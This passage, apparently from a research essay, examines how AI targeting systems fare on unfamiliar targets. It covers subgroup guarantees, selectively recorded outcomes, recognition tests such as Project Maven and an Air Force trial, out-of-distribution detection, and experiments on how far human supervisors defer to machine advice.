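One crude method is to widen the ranges until they hold for 99 percent of the whole population. Misses then make up at most 1 percent of all cases, so a subgroup that is a tenth of the population has a failure rate of at most 10 percent, even if every miss falls in it. The main theorem is that no method can do essentially better, as measured by the average width of its ranges. To keep the same 10 percent limit for subgroups of one percent, the ranges must hold 99.9 percent of the time overall, and they keep widening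 as the subgroups shrink. A range wide enough to be safe for every rare type might be too wide to be useful to the operator, running from no interruption to a permanent one.

The theorem applies to guarantees that need no assumptions. If similar targets respond similarly, a model with enough data can make good predictions for individual targets. That assumption often holds in medicine and for machines, but it is riskier for equipment that an opponent has redesigned.

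Developers can also name the subgroups in advance and set a separate margin for each, if they have enough records. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), ranges with a 90 percent target held for 86.7 to 92.3 percent of people, depending on which of twelve race and education groups they belonged to, a modest spread. Separate margins helped some of the groups that fell short but widened the overall gap, because small groups had too few records for a reliable margin.

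*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, identifies two causes of failure. A common margin of error fails for a group whose large errors are more extreme than the population's, and a separate margin fails for a group with few records. Developers cannot set a separate margin for a type of target that has no records, and they cannot tell whether the common margin is wide enough.

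### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of this assumes that the recorded targets are a fair sample. But a force learns what jamming does to a drone only if someone decided to jam it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. The name dates from 2017, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to an older problem in medicine. Doctors order the definitive test mostly for patients they already suspect are ill, which can bias estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is.

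D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. If the software would have refused one of those applicants, the company could check whether that person had defaulted. It had no such record for applicants whom the officers had turned down and the software would have approved.

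Suppose operators try to jam 60 out of 100 drones and succeed with 45, a rate of 75 percent. They leave the other 40 alone, perhaps because those look like a different model. A system that tried to jam all 100 could succeed with anywhere from 45 to 85. That range is as wide as the group left alone, and more records won't narrow it if operators keep making the same choices.

Analysts often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. This fails for a kind that never appears, because there are no records to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, make this criticism of the standard corrections and find that they often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. They suggest using the cases on which experts consistently agree.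 A model can then learn to leave alone the targets that experts consistently chose not to engage, but the experts' agreement does not show what would have happened if those targets had been engaged.

A model that keeps learning creates gaps in its own data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems that see an outcome only when their own score for a case passes a threshold. In the drone example, one failed jamming attempt lowers the estimate for that drone from 0.72 to 0.45, below the 0.65 of the second action, so the system stops jamming it. Yet a quarter of the drones that survive one attempt are of the vulnerable kind and survived by chance, which the system never discovers because it no longer tries to jam them. Underestimates can therefore last indefinitely, whereas the system corrects overestimates because it acts on them and sees the failures.

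*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomly assigning AI recommendations to some human decision-makers and not to others. D'Amour explains that this design measures exactly how much the recommendations improve people's decisions, even though many outcomes stay hidden. For a system deciding alone, the same data give only upper and lower limits on its performance. A good record as an adviser therefore doesn't show how the software, acting alone, would perform on the targets that its human users declined.

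There may be no data on harm to bystanders. Just Security reports that the Israeli army rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers could not assess the estimates. Without this data, a model can be wrong for years with no recorded errors.

### When ignoring the differences costs little

Averages are often the right tool. Just Security describes how Allied statisticians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate German tank production. They estimated 246 tanks a month, while estimates from conventional intelligence were 1,400. German records later showed 245. The question was about a total, so it did not matter whether the estimate described any particular tank. A commander deciding how many jammers to buy faces a similar question.

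Sometimes ignoring the differences is also nearly harmless for decisions about individual targets. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, a July paper from the Naval Postgraduate School and Berkeley, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a defender facing several incoming threats, such as missiles, some harder to stop than others. In each round, the defender divides a fixed number of interceptors among the threats, then sees which threats remain and can divide the next round's interceptors among those.

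The researchers compared the best possible strategy with one that spreads interceptors evenly across threats and needs no information about how hard each threat is to stop. The even split is optimal if all threats are equally hard to stop, or if there are at most two interceptors per round. If the differences between threats are bounded and the supply of interceptors grows along with the number of threats, the even split takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds to stop them all, however many there are. In calculations with two to seven threats, its average shortfall from the best strategy was at most 15 percent on each of three measures of success. The shortfall grew as the threats became more different and as the defender used more interceptors per threat in each round.

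Feedback explains much of this. A threat that survives the first round is probably one of the hard ones, and it gets more attention because it is still there. The same happens in the drone example if the operator sees the result of each attempt before making the next. With one attempt, not knowing the drone's type lowers the chance of success by 10.5 percentage points, as above. With two, the best plan is to jam first and then switch to the second action, and the loss falls to 5.4 points. With three, it is about 2 points.

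Without the feedback, if the defender has a single round and must stop every threat, the even split can do exponentially worse than the best strategy as the number of threats grows. For ten threats, with interceptors that divide evenly among them, the theorem guarantees only about 2.5 percent of the best achievable chance of stopping them all. That is a worst case with extreme differences between threats, but a defender who knows nothing about the threats can't rule it out.

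A strike on a building with people in it resembles the single round, because the commander makes one decision and learns the result too late to change it. The study measures success only by time, threats stopped and interceptors wasted. An error in its model leads to an extra shot or an extra round, which the defender can usually make up for. The measures don't include bystander deaths, which a better second attempt can't reverse. Every object in the model is also known to be a threat, and the only unknown is how hard it is to stop.

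The argument for using averages in these cases is that there may be no other estimate. Just Security expects the Israeli army to argue that it had no feasible way to get better intelligence in the first weeks of the war. It doubts that this holds as a general rule, since drones watched the whole of Gaza around the clock and could observe almost any building within minutes. Observing the building first would provide information about that particular target, as the end of a round does in the defensive model, but before anyone had fired.

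## Tests of recognition and engagement models on unfamiliar targets

Observing a target before firing helps only if the system can identify it. Most public tests of learned targeting models measure this ability, usually as accuracy, the share of pictures that a recognition model labels correctly. How well accuracy predicts performance on unfamiliar targets depends on which pictures the testers kept out of training.

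### What testers hold back

The simplest way to test a recognition model is to shuffle all the pictures, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper critical of such weapons, describe this random split as common practice. Because the test pictures come from the same places, cameras and days as the training pictures, a high score means that the model works on pictures similar to those it was trained on. If one side changes its uniforms halfway through a war, the score no longer applies.

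Video makes the problem worse. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so randomly splitting them puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Counting frames also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile advertised as using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. That is about nine hours of footage at 24 frames per second, or less than four at 60.

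Radar research had a similar problem for decades. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, and works at night and through cloud. Most research on recognising vehicles in these pictures has used MSTAR, a dataset that the US military collected in the 1990s. In the standard test, developers train a model on ten vehicle types with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then test it on the same types at 15 degrees. Good models score above 99 percent. Some of that accuracy may come from the ground around the vehicles, which is also similar in the two sets. Researchers found that models could often identify the vehicle from the ground alone. In harder versions of the test, accuracy usually stays high when the radar looks down at 30 degrees but drops by tens of percentage points at 45.

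*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset about ten times as large, with more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types. The team tested 15 recognition methods in seven settings. The methods did much worse in settings that left a whole condition out of training, such as a kind of scene or a range of viewing directions, than when training and test conditions matched. The vehicle types were the same in training and testing, so these settings test whether a method can recognize known types in new conditions.

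When a target type is left out of training, the correct label is not among the model's options, so its accuracy on that type can only be zero. The best response is to report that no label fits. Testers therefore measure how often the model does this instead of measuring accuracy.

### The Air Force recogniser

The best-known failure on unfamiliar data comes from a US Air Force test in 2021. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles using a second sensor that viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it was "confident that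 it was right 90 percent of the time".

If that last phrase means that the program's average confidence was 90 percent, the program overstated its accuracy by 65 percentage points. If it means that the program was confident about 90 percent of the objects, at least 65 percent of its answers were both confident and wrong. In either case, having the program abstain when its confidence was low would have prevented few of the errors.

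The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the result which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm and still supported using AI to find targets. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Driverless-car companies can photograph more pedestrians, but it is much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, so researchers increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones.

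Later accounts have made the test sound more like combat. Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment. He gave the figure aloud as an approximation, without a count of images. It illustrates how much a model's confidence and accuracy can differ, but not how often they do.

### Project Maven in clear weather and snow

Accounts conflict on the early accuracy of Project Maven, the US image-recognition programme. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

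Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 objects, and the software correctly labels 80 of them but also marks 90 places where there is nothing of interest. It has found 80 percent of the objects, yet 90 of its 170 detections, or 53 percent, are wrong. An operator has to look at every mark, so the second figure better reflects the experience of using the software. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it.

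Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the Maven software, which fell below 30 percent in snow. As far as is publicly known, the Army has released no test report for these figures, so it is unclear how many images they are based on or whether the soldiers and the software were shown the same ones.

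In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, traces this to training data from earlier operations, mainly in Afghanistan. Staff collected new satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing suspected positions to the Ukrainians.

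So a large organisation with its own satellites and suppliers on call needed up to three months to adapt its software to an unfamiliar setting. Retraining became routine afterwards. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews, describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They could notice because they were looking at the same images as the software. Operators can't do this for a weapon that has lost contact with them. Neither account gives accuracy before and after retraining, so it is unknown how much accuracy improved.

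Moving an algorithm to a new platform has gone less well. Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the US drones she investigated. Developers took Maven algorithms that had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to run on drones, using a large amount of data on Chinese ships. The adapted algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer correctly. She also blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so failed recognition cannot explain all of the disappointing outcome.

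### Measurements on footage from Ukraine

A more recent study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), tested an off-the-shelf model that matches pictures to written labels, without training it further on military vehicles. The team cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and labelled them by function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. The model was right 81 percent of the time on the first video, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third. The team attributes the variation to video quality.

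A tester who had only the first and third videos would have expected more than 80 percent and been badly wrong about the second. Three videos are too few to estimate how often footage like the second turns up. It is also unclear how unfamiliar any of the pictures were, because the videos were public and may have been in the model's training data. The team did not try to build the best possible recogniser, so a model tuned for the task, or a newer general one, might do better.

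The study aimed to find out which conditions make a model fail. The team first converts each test picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. They then subtract the average list for the picture's vehicle type. What remains should mostly reflect the surroundings, and software groups the pictures by these remainders. A second model describes what the pictures in each group have in common. If many of the errors fall in a group whose pictures all show smoke, the testers know to improve how the model handles smoke.

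The method picked out dog photographs to which the team had added effects such as snow, rain or blur. It grouped military pictures by surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the team does not consider the method ready for fully automatic checking. Two difficulties are that the general models it uses were trained on comparatively few military images and that military recordings cover few settings. The largest military set in the study has 1,813 pictures, all taken from 80 videos recorded at one site in France and one in Norway.

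*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes checking whether a system's data are large, varied and accurate enough for its intended mission, since a recogniser that works well in clear weather may fail in fog. The Dutch results show that this is hard to judge from the number of pictures, because 289 pictures from three videos are closer to three independent observations than to 289 when assessing whether a model copes with new surroundings.

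### Simulated engagements

A recognition model labels the target, and an engagement policy, a rule that may itself be learned, then chooses the action. Researchers usually test these policies in simulators, where they can run thousands of engagements cheaply, and they often report that a policy handles unfamiliar situations.

Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a policy to divide weapons among moving targets. They report results close to those of a conventional optimisation method, at about a thousand times the speed. Each simulated strike is new in the sense that the simulator randomly draws the number of weapons and targets, their positions, the values of the targets and the risk of interception from ranges the researchers chose.

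In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center gave a defensive version of the task to a large language model. The model receives the positions and speeds of interceptors and incoming threats, along with the priorities of the places to defend, and assigns interceptors to threats. The researchers claim better consistency and adaptability, by which they mean that the assignment responds to context and to changes during an engagement. The setup leaves out threats of a kind that nobody has described to the system, because it assumes that a central coordinator knows the state of every interceptor, threat and defended place.

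Random variation of this kind is a useful test of whether a policy has memorised particular scenarios, but a weak test of how it handles unfamiliar targets, because designers can vary only what they have thought of, within limits they consider plausible. For the invented drones from the previous sections, suppose a simulator draws each drone's jamming success rate at random between 0.7 and 0.9, while the second action succeeds with probability 0.65 against every drone. Always jamming is then the best policy in every test, however many drones the simulator generates. If an opponent introduces a drone that jamming stops only 30 percent of the time, the policy succeeds less than half as often as the second action would, and the test results would not have revealed this weakness.

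The simulated sensors raise a similar doubt. In the strike study, the sensor misjudges a target's value 10 percent of the time, always by one step, regardless of distance or viewing angle. The researchers call this a simplification and plan a better model. But viewing angle was one of the conditions that changed when the Air Force program's accuracy fell to about 25 percent. A policy trained on small, evenly spread errors has no practice with a sensor that is wrong about most objects.

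The language model's general training covers far more than one simulator, which might help it reason about an odd situation, but a test with complete information about every threat can't show whether it does. Stronger tests would use scenarios written by a separate team, or ranges absent from the policy's training, and the strongest would compare the simulator with real events.

The public evidence on effect models includes almost no comparison with real events. The strike study's benchmark formula counts a target as destroyed if at least one of the weapons assigned to it gets through. The policy has to work out which weapons are likely to arrive, but the formula assumes their effect, so an unfamiliar target cannot respond differently to the same action. Anyone with labelled pictures can test a recogniser, but testing an effect model requires records of what actions did to real targets. Armed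 forces seldom publish these records and, as the previous section described, collect them selectively. The accuracy figures above are therefore little evidence of how well any system predicts effects.

### How a system might notice an unfamiliar target

A system that detected an unfamiliar target could abstain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats this as part of reliability, which it says includes telling users when the software cannot reach a reliable result because its confidence is low or the case is ambiguous.

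The easiest sign of an unfamiliar target to obtain is the recognition model's own confidence. As the first section explained, an object that fits every category badly can still get a high percentage, so developers may instead use the raw scores from which the percentages are calculated. They can also train several models from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. If one model labels a combine harvester a tank and another labels it a truck, the labels are probably unreliable. But models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which this comparison would miss.

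A novelty detector measures how far an object lies from the training data. It can use the same kind of number lists as the Dutch study, comparing a new picture's list with the average list for each known type. If the nearest average is too far away, the detector flags the object as unfamiliar. Developers set the cut-off using familiar objects, for example so that 95 percent of them pass.

Measured rates of detecting unfamiliar inputs vary widely, and the best-known ones come from tests on civilian photographs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a model on ten everyday categories and tested it on pictures from a different collection. When the cut-off was set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, the model's ordinary confidence score accepted 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones, while the team's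 adjusted score accepted 4.3 percent. Other researchers later objected that such methods need unfamiliar examples to tune their settings, and a developer may not have those examples.

Unfamiliar objects are harder to spot when they resemble familiar ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on two collections of small photographs with similar subjects, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The score was how often a detector rated a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random familiar one, and guessing would score 50 percent. The best earlier result was 85 percent. A model first trained on millions of other photographs reached 96 percent, and 98.7 percent after seeing one example of each unfamiliar category. Those photographs included many animals and vehicles, so the test categories were probably less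 new to the model than the design suggests. The gain from a single example is encouraging for a force that has captured or photographed one specimen of a new type.

These results show that detectors flag many unfamiliar objects, which counts against the strongest version of ARI's claim, that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will make errors that neither the operator nor the system can flag in real time. ARI's milder claim, that nobody can rely on detectors to flag unfamiliar objects consistently, has theoretical support.

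*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies algorithms that train only on familiar categories and then have to handle a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar objects. It calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best achievable result for every situation in a specified range. It proves that this is generally impossible when familiar and unfamiliar objects can look the same.

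Suppose a blurred outline could be a known truck or an unknown decoy. In a war where one in ten such outlines is a decoy, it is better to accept the outline as a truck, but where nine in ten are decoys, it is better to abstain. The training data contain only trucks and are identical in both cases, so any algorithm makes the same choice in both wars and is wrong in one of them, however many pictures of trucks it is trained on.

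Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even without any overlap, if nothing limits what the unfamiliar objects may be. It becomes learnable under certain restrictions, some of which they consider realistic. An opponent who uses camouflage and decoys is trying to create the overlap that makes detection unlearnable.

These detectors also use only what the sensor records. In the earlier example of a new radio in an old airframe, the drone looks exactly like its predecessors, so no test of visual novelty would flag it. The recognition model names it correctly, but the effect model's prediction is wrong. A detector could flag the drone only if the sensor picked up some trace of the new radio, or after the first attempts at jamming had failed.

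### The cost of abstaining

Raising the cut-off makes a system act on fewer unfamiliar objects, but also on fewer familiar ones. In an invented example, a system gives each object a familiarity score. The scores average 2 for familiar objects and 0 for unfamiliar ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is a fairly good detector, since a familiar object outscores an unfamiliar one 92 percent of the time. The system encounters 1,000 objects, 900 of them familiar, and acts only on those that reach the cut-off.

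| Cut-off score | Familiar objects it declines | Unfamiliar objects it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 143 | 16 |
| 2 | 450 | 2 |

Raising the cut-off from 0 to 2 almost eliminates action on unfamiliar objects, but the system then declines half of the objects it could have handled. A better detector would improve every row, but there would still be a trade-off between these two errors.

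The choice of cut-off also goes out of date when the mix of objects changes. At a cut-off of 1, about one in 50 of the objects the system acts on is unfamiliar. If the opponent brings in enough new equipment that half of the 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, the figure rises to about one in six with the same detector and cut-off. A test on the first mix would therefore have given a rate eight times too low. Refusals also rise from 227 to 500 per 1,000 objects, which could alert a person to the change, but only if the system reports them.

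How much a refusal matters depends on what follows it. If the system passes the object to an operator with time to look, each refusal takes some of that person's attention, and hundreds may take more than the operator has. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer the decision to an operator, so refusing means giving up the attack. If a gun defending a ship wrongly declines to fire at a missile, the ship may sink, which is a reason to set a low cut-off for firing.

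Surroundings also affect how much a model needs to recognise. People involved in US planning have argued to Manson that in a war in the western Pacific, once commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, anything still there would probably be hostile, so an algorithm that could detect a ship without knowing which one would be good enough. Almost no vessel is unfamiliar to a model with such a broad category, but the category would also include a fishing boat that missed the warning to leave.

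## Experiments on people who supervise targeting systems

A wrong prediction with a high enough score passes any cut-off, and then only the person who approves the attack or watches the system can stop it. That person may have to spot a wrong identification, such as a combine harvester labelled as a tank, or an overconfident effect prediction, such as a 0.9 chance of jamming a drone that usually resists jamming. They may also have to notice that the system has no data on the object. Researchers have run several experiments on wrong identifications but hardly any on effect predictions or new objects.

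### Trusting too much and too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an AI adviser more than its reliability justifies. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice and use one's own judgement even though the evidence favours the machine.

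Aversion to automation can also lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Researchers need to know what a person thought before receiving the advice to detect either tendency. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's initial answers with their final ones. People rely on the machine too much when they abandon a correct answer for its wrong advice, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite its correct advice. If the person and the machine agree from the start, the comparison cannot measure reliance.

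### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

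Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some knowledge, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds cut the time limit from ten seconds to seven and also changed how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

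Switching to the recommended answer was sometimes correct, because half of the recommendations were right. Participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in untimed practice, so following the advice would lower their accuracy only slightly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They estimate that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets had also scored higher in practice, 77 percent to 52 percent, but they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

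The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that aversion is much more common than bias. That figure may be misleading. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet its total for the cadets, 516 trials, is almost exactly what all the easier rounds with AI advice would give (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). If every such round was included, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and didn't switch would count as having rejected correct advice. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent would then also understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, since some participants' first answers were already wrong.

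Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. The comparison group hardly reacted to the label. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible in general, but in the experiment the label had no connection to whether the advice was right. A record of testing can also be a poor guide when the target is unfamiliar, because a recogniser may have passed extensive tests on other vehicles.

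Advice that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a recogniser correctly label hundreds of familiar vehicles may struggle to question its label for an unfamiliar one.

### Advice that people can and cannot check

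*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported far more deference. The 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

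When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. Online accuracy was below chance because most of the answers participants changed had been right. When the robot happened to agree, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

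Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found a quite different reaction in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. The person might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be inaccurate, which may have led them to ignore the software. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

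A plausible reason for the contrast is that the trainees could see what the person was holding, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but Holbrook's laboratory results support it. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had averaged 66 percent initial confidence, against 49 percent for those who gave way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a civilian experiment, found that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42 percent lower odds of adopting conflicting AI advice. Supervisors of a targeting system are likely to be least confident when the target is new.

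For the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed.

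This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always rubber-stamp a machine's output, an assumption that reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza had strengthened. Shereshevsky himself advises caution about a single study. Preferring a human source also doesn't show that soldiers catch errors, since someone can trust an officer more than a program and still approve most of the program's mistakes.

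None of these experiments varied how many recommendations a person had to handle per hour, which matters for a supervisor who must check hundreds of them. Legal advisers, who review strikes in many armed forces, did not take part as a separate group.

### Effect predictions and new objects

A supervisor who doubts a label can look at the picture again, but can only check a predicted effect against experience of other targets, because the effect hasn't happened yet.

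No published military experiment appears to have tested whether people can spot an overconfident effect prediction. The closest civilian evidence is *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which showed participants a model's predicted outcome alongside its recommendation. In its preliminary results, participants who saw predicted outcomes overrode only 29 percent of the wrong recommendations, and overall accuracy was around 66 percent with or without the predictions.

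The overconfidence simulated in laboratories is also mild. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulated an overconfident assistant by drawing its true chance of being right from a range between 50 percent and the confidence it displayed, with values near the top of the range more likely. An answer displayed at 90 percent is right about 77 percent of the time, a gap of 13 points. The gap in the Air Force test may have been about 65 points, and people who can cope with a small gap may not be able to cope with one that large.

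Experiments have tested just as poorly whether people notice that an object is new. In the aircraft and robot experiments, every object belonged to one of two groups, and participants could not answer that it fitted neither. The Australian trainees could hold their fire when unsure, but the rifles, cameras and phones in their experiment were familiar objects.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that people should catch more of a model's errors on inputs unlike its training data, because the patterns the model learned may not apply there and people might be less affected by the change. Anyone who grew up near a farm, for example, would recognise the harvester. People lose that advantage with a drone that has a new radio in an old airframe, because it looks familiar to them too. Even when people reject a wrong answer about a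 new object, they may think the model confused two known types.

### Remedies

One proposal is to display the system's uncertainty. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a comparison of interface designs, people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that the quality of the AI's explanation substantially affected whether they switched.

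A display can only help if the number on it is informative, though people might learn to discount a misleading one. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) practised over many rounds predicting whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone. This kind of learning depends on finding out which answers were right. Supervisors have had no such feedback on a target that nobody has engaged, and a discount they learned on familiar targets may be far too small for it.

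Explanations have a similar weakness. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them more accurate than the AI's prediction alone had. The Israeli researchers report that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation and reduced aversion to machine advice. The extra approvals would be an improvement if they went to sound recommendations, but a smaller gap in approval between human and machine advice cannot show that they did.

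Showing the nearest past cases gives the supervisor something to check. Participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) saw two similar examples with the AI's prediction for each. Many rightly overrode the AI when it had been wrong about both, but one error was usually not enough to make them do so. For the drone with the new radio, the nearest past cases would be older drones that jamming had stopped, so the display would reassure the operator when a warning was needed. It might work better if it also showed how different those cases were from the new drone, or that none came from the new type.

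Another proposal is to make people commit to their own estimate before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all did this, but those in Holbrook's robot experiments still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Committing to an estimate first is therefore not enough protection by itself. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but the targeting experiments did not compare people with and without them.

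A person's first estimate may not be independent either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An officer trained for months on a system's recommendations may have learned to classify unfamiliar targets as the system does.

Armed forces could also record when supervisors reject a recommendation. These experiments did not test whether keeping such a record changes behaviour, and a count of rejections is hard to interpret. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two supervisors each reject 12. One rejects 3 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones, while the other rejects all 10 wrong ones and 2 right ones. To tell them apart, the record would need each supervisor's first estimate, the advice and, if known, what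 the object really was.

### What people say about trust

Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but what people say about AI is a poor guide to how they act on its advice. Slightly more of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Yet the two groups had almost the same overall trust score, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. General beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The general statements in the survey also did not cover unfamiliar targets. A respondent can worry about AI in general and still accept a high-confidence label when a decision is due in seven seconds.

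### How well people do alone

Defenders of these systems can reply that unaided people also misjudge targets, and the experiments support this. In each task below, guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Participants | Task | Correct before any advice |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults (Horowitz and Kahn) | Friendly or hostile aircraft, untimed practice | 53% |
| 236 West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Same | 77% |
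| 135 laboratory participants (Holbrook and colleagues) | Remembering an enemy or civilian symbol | 72% |
| 423 online participants (Holbrook and colleagues) | Same | 65% |

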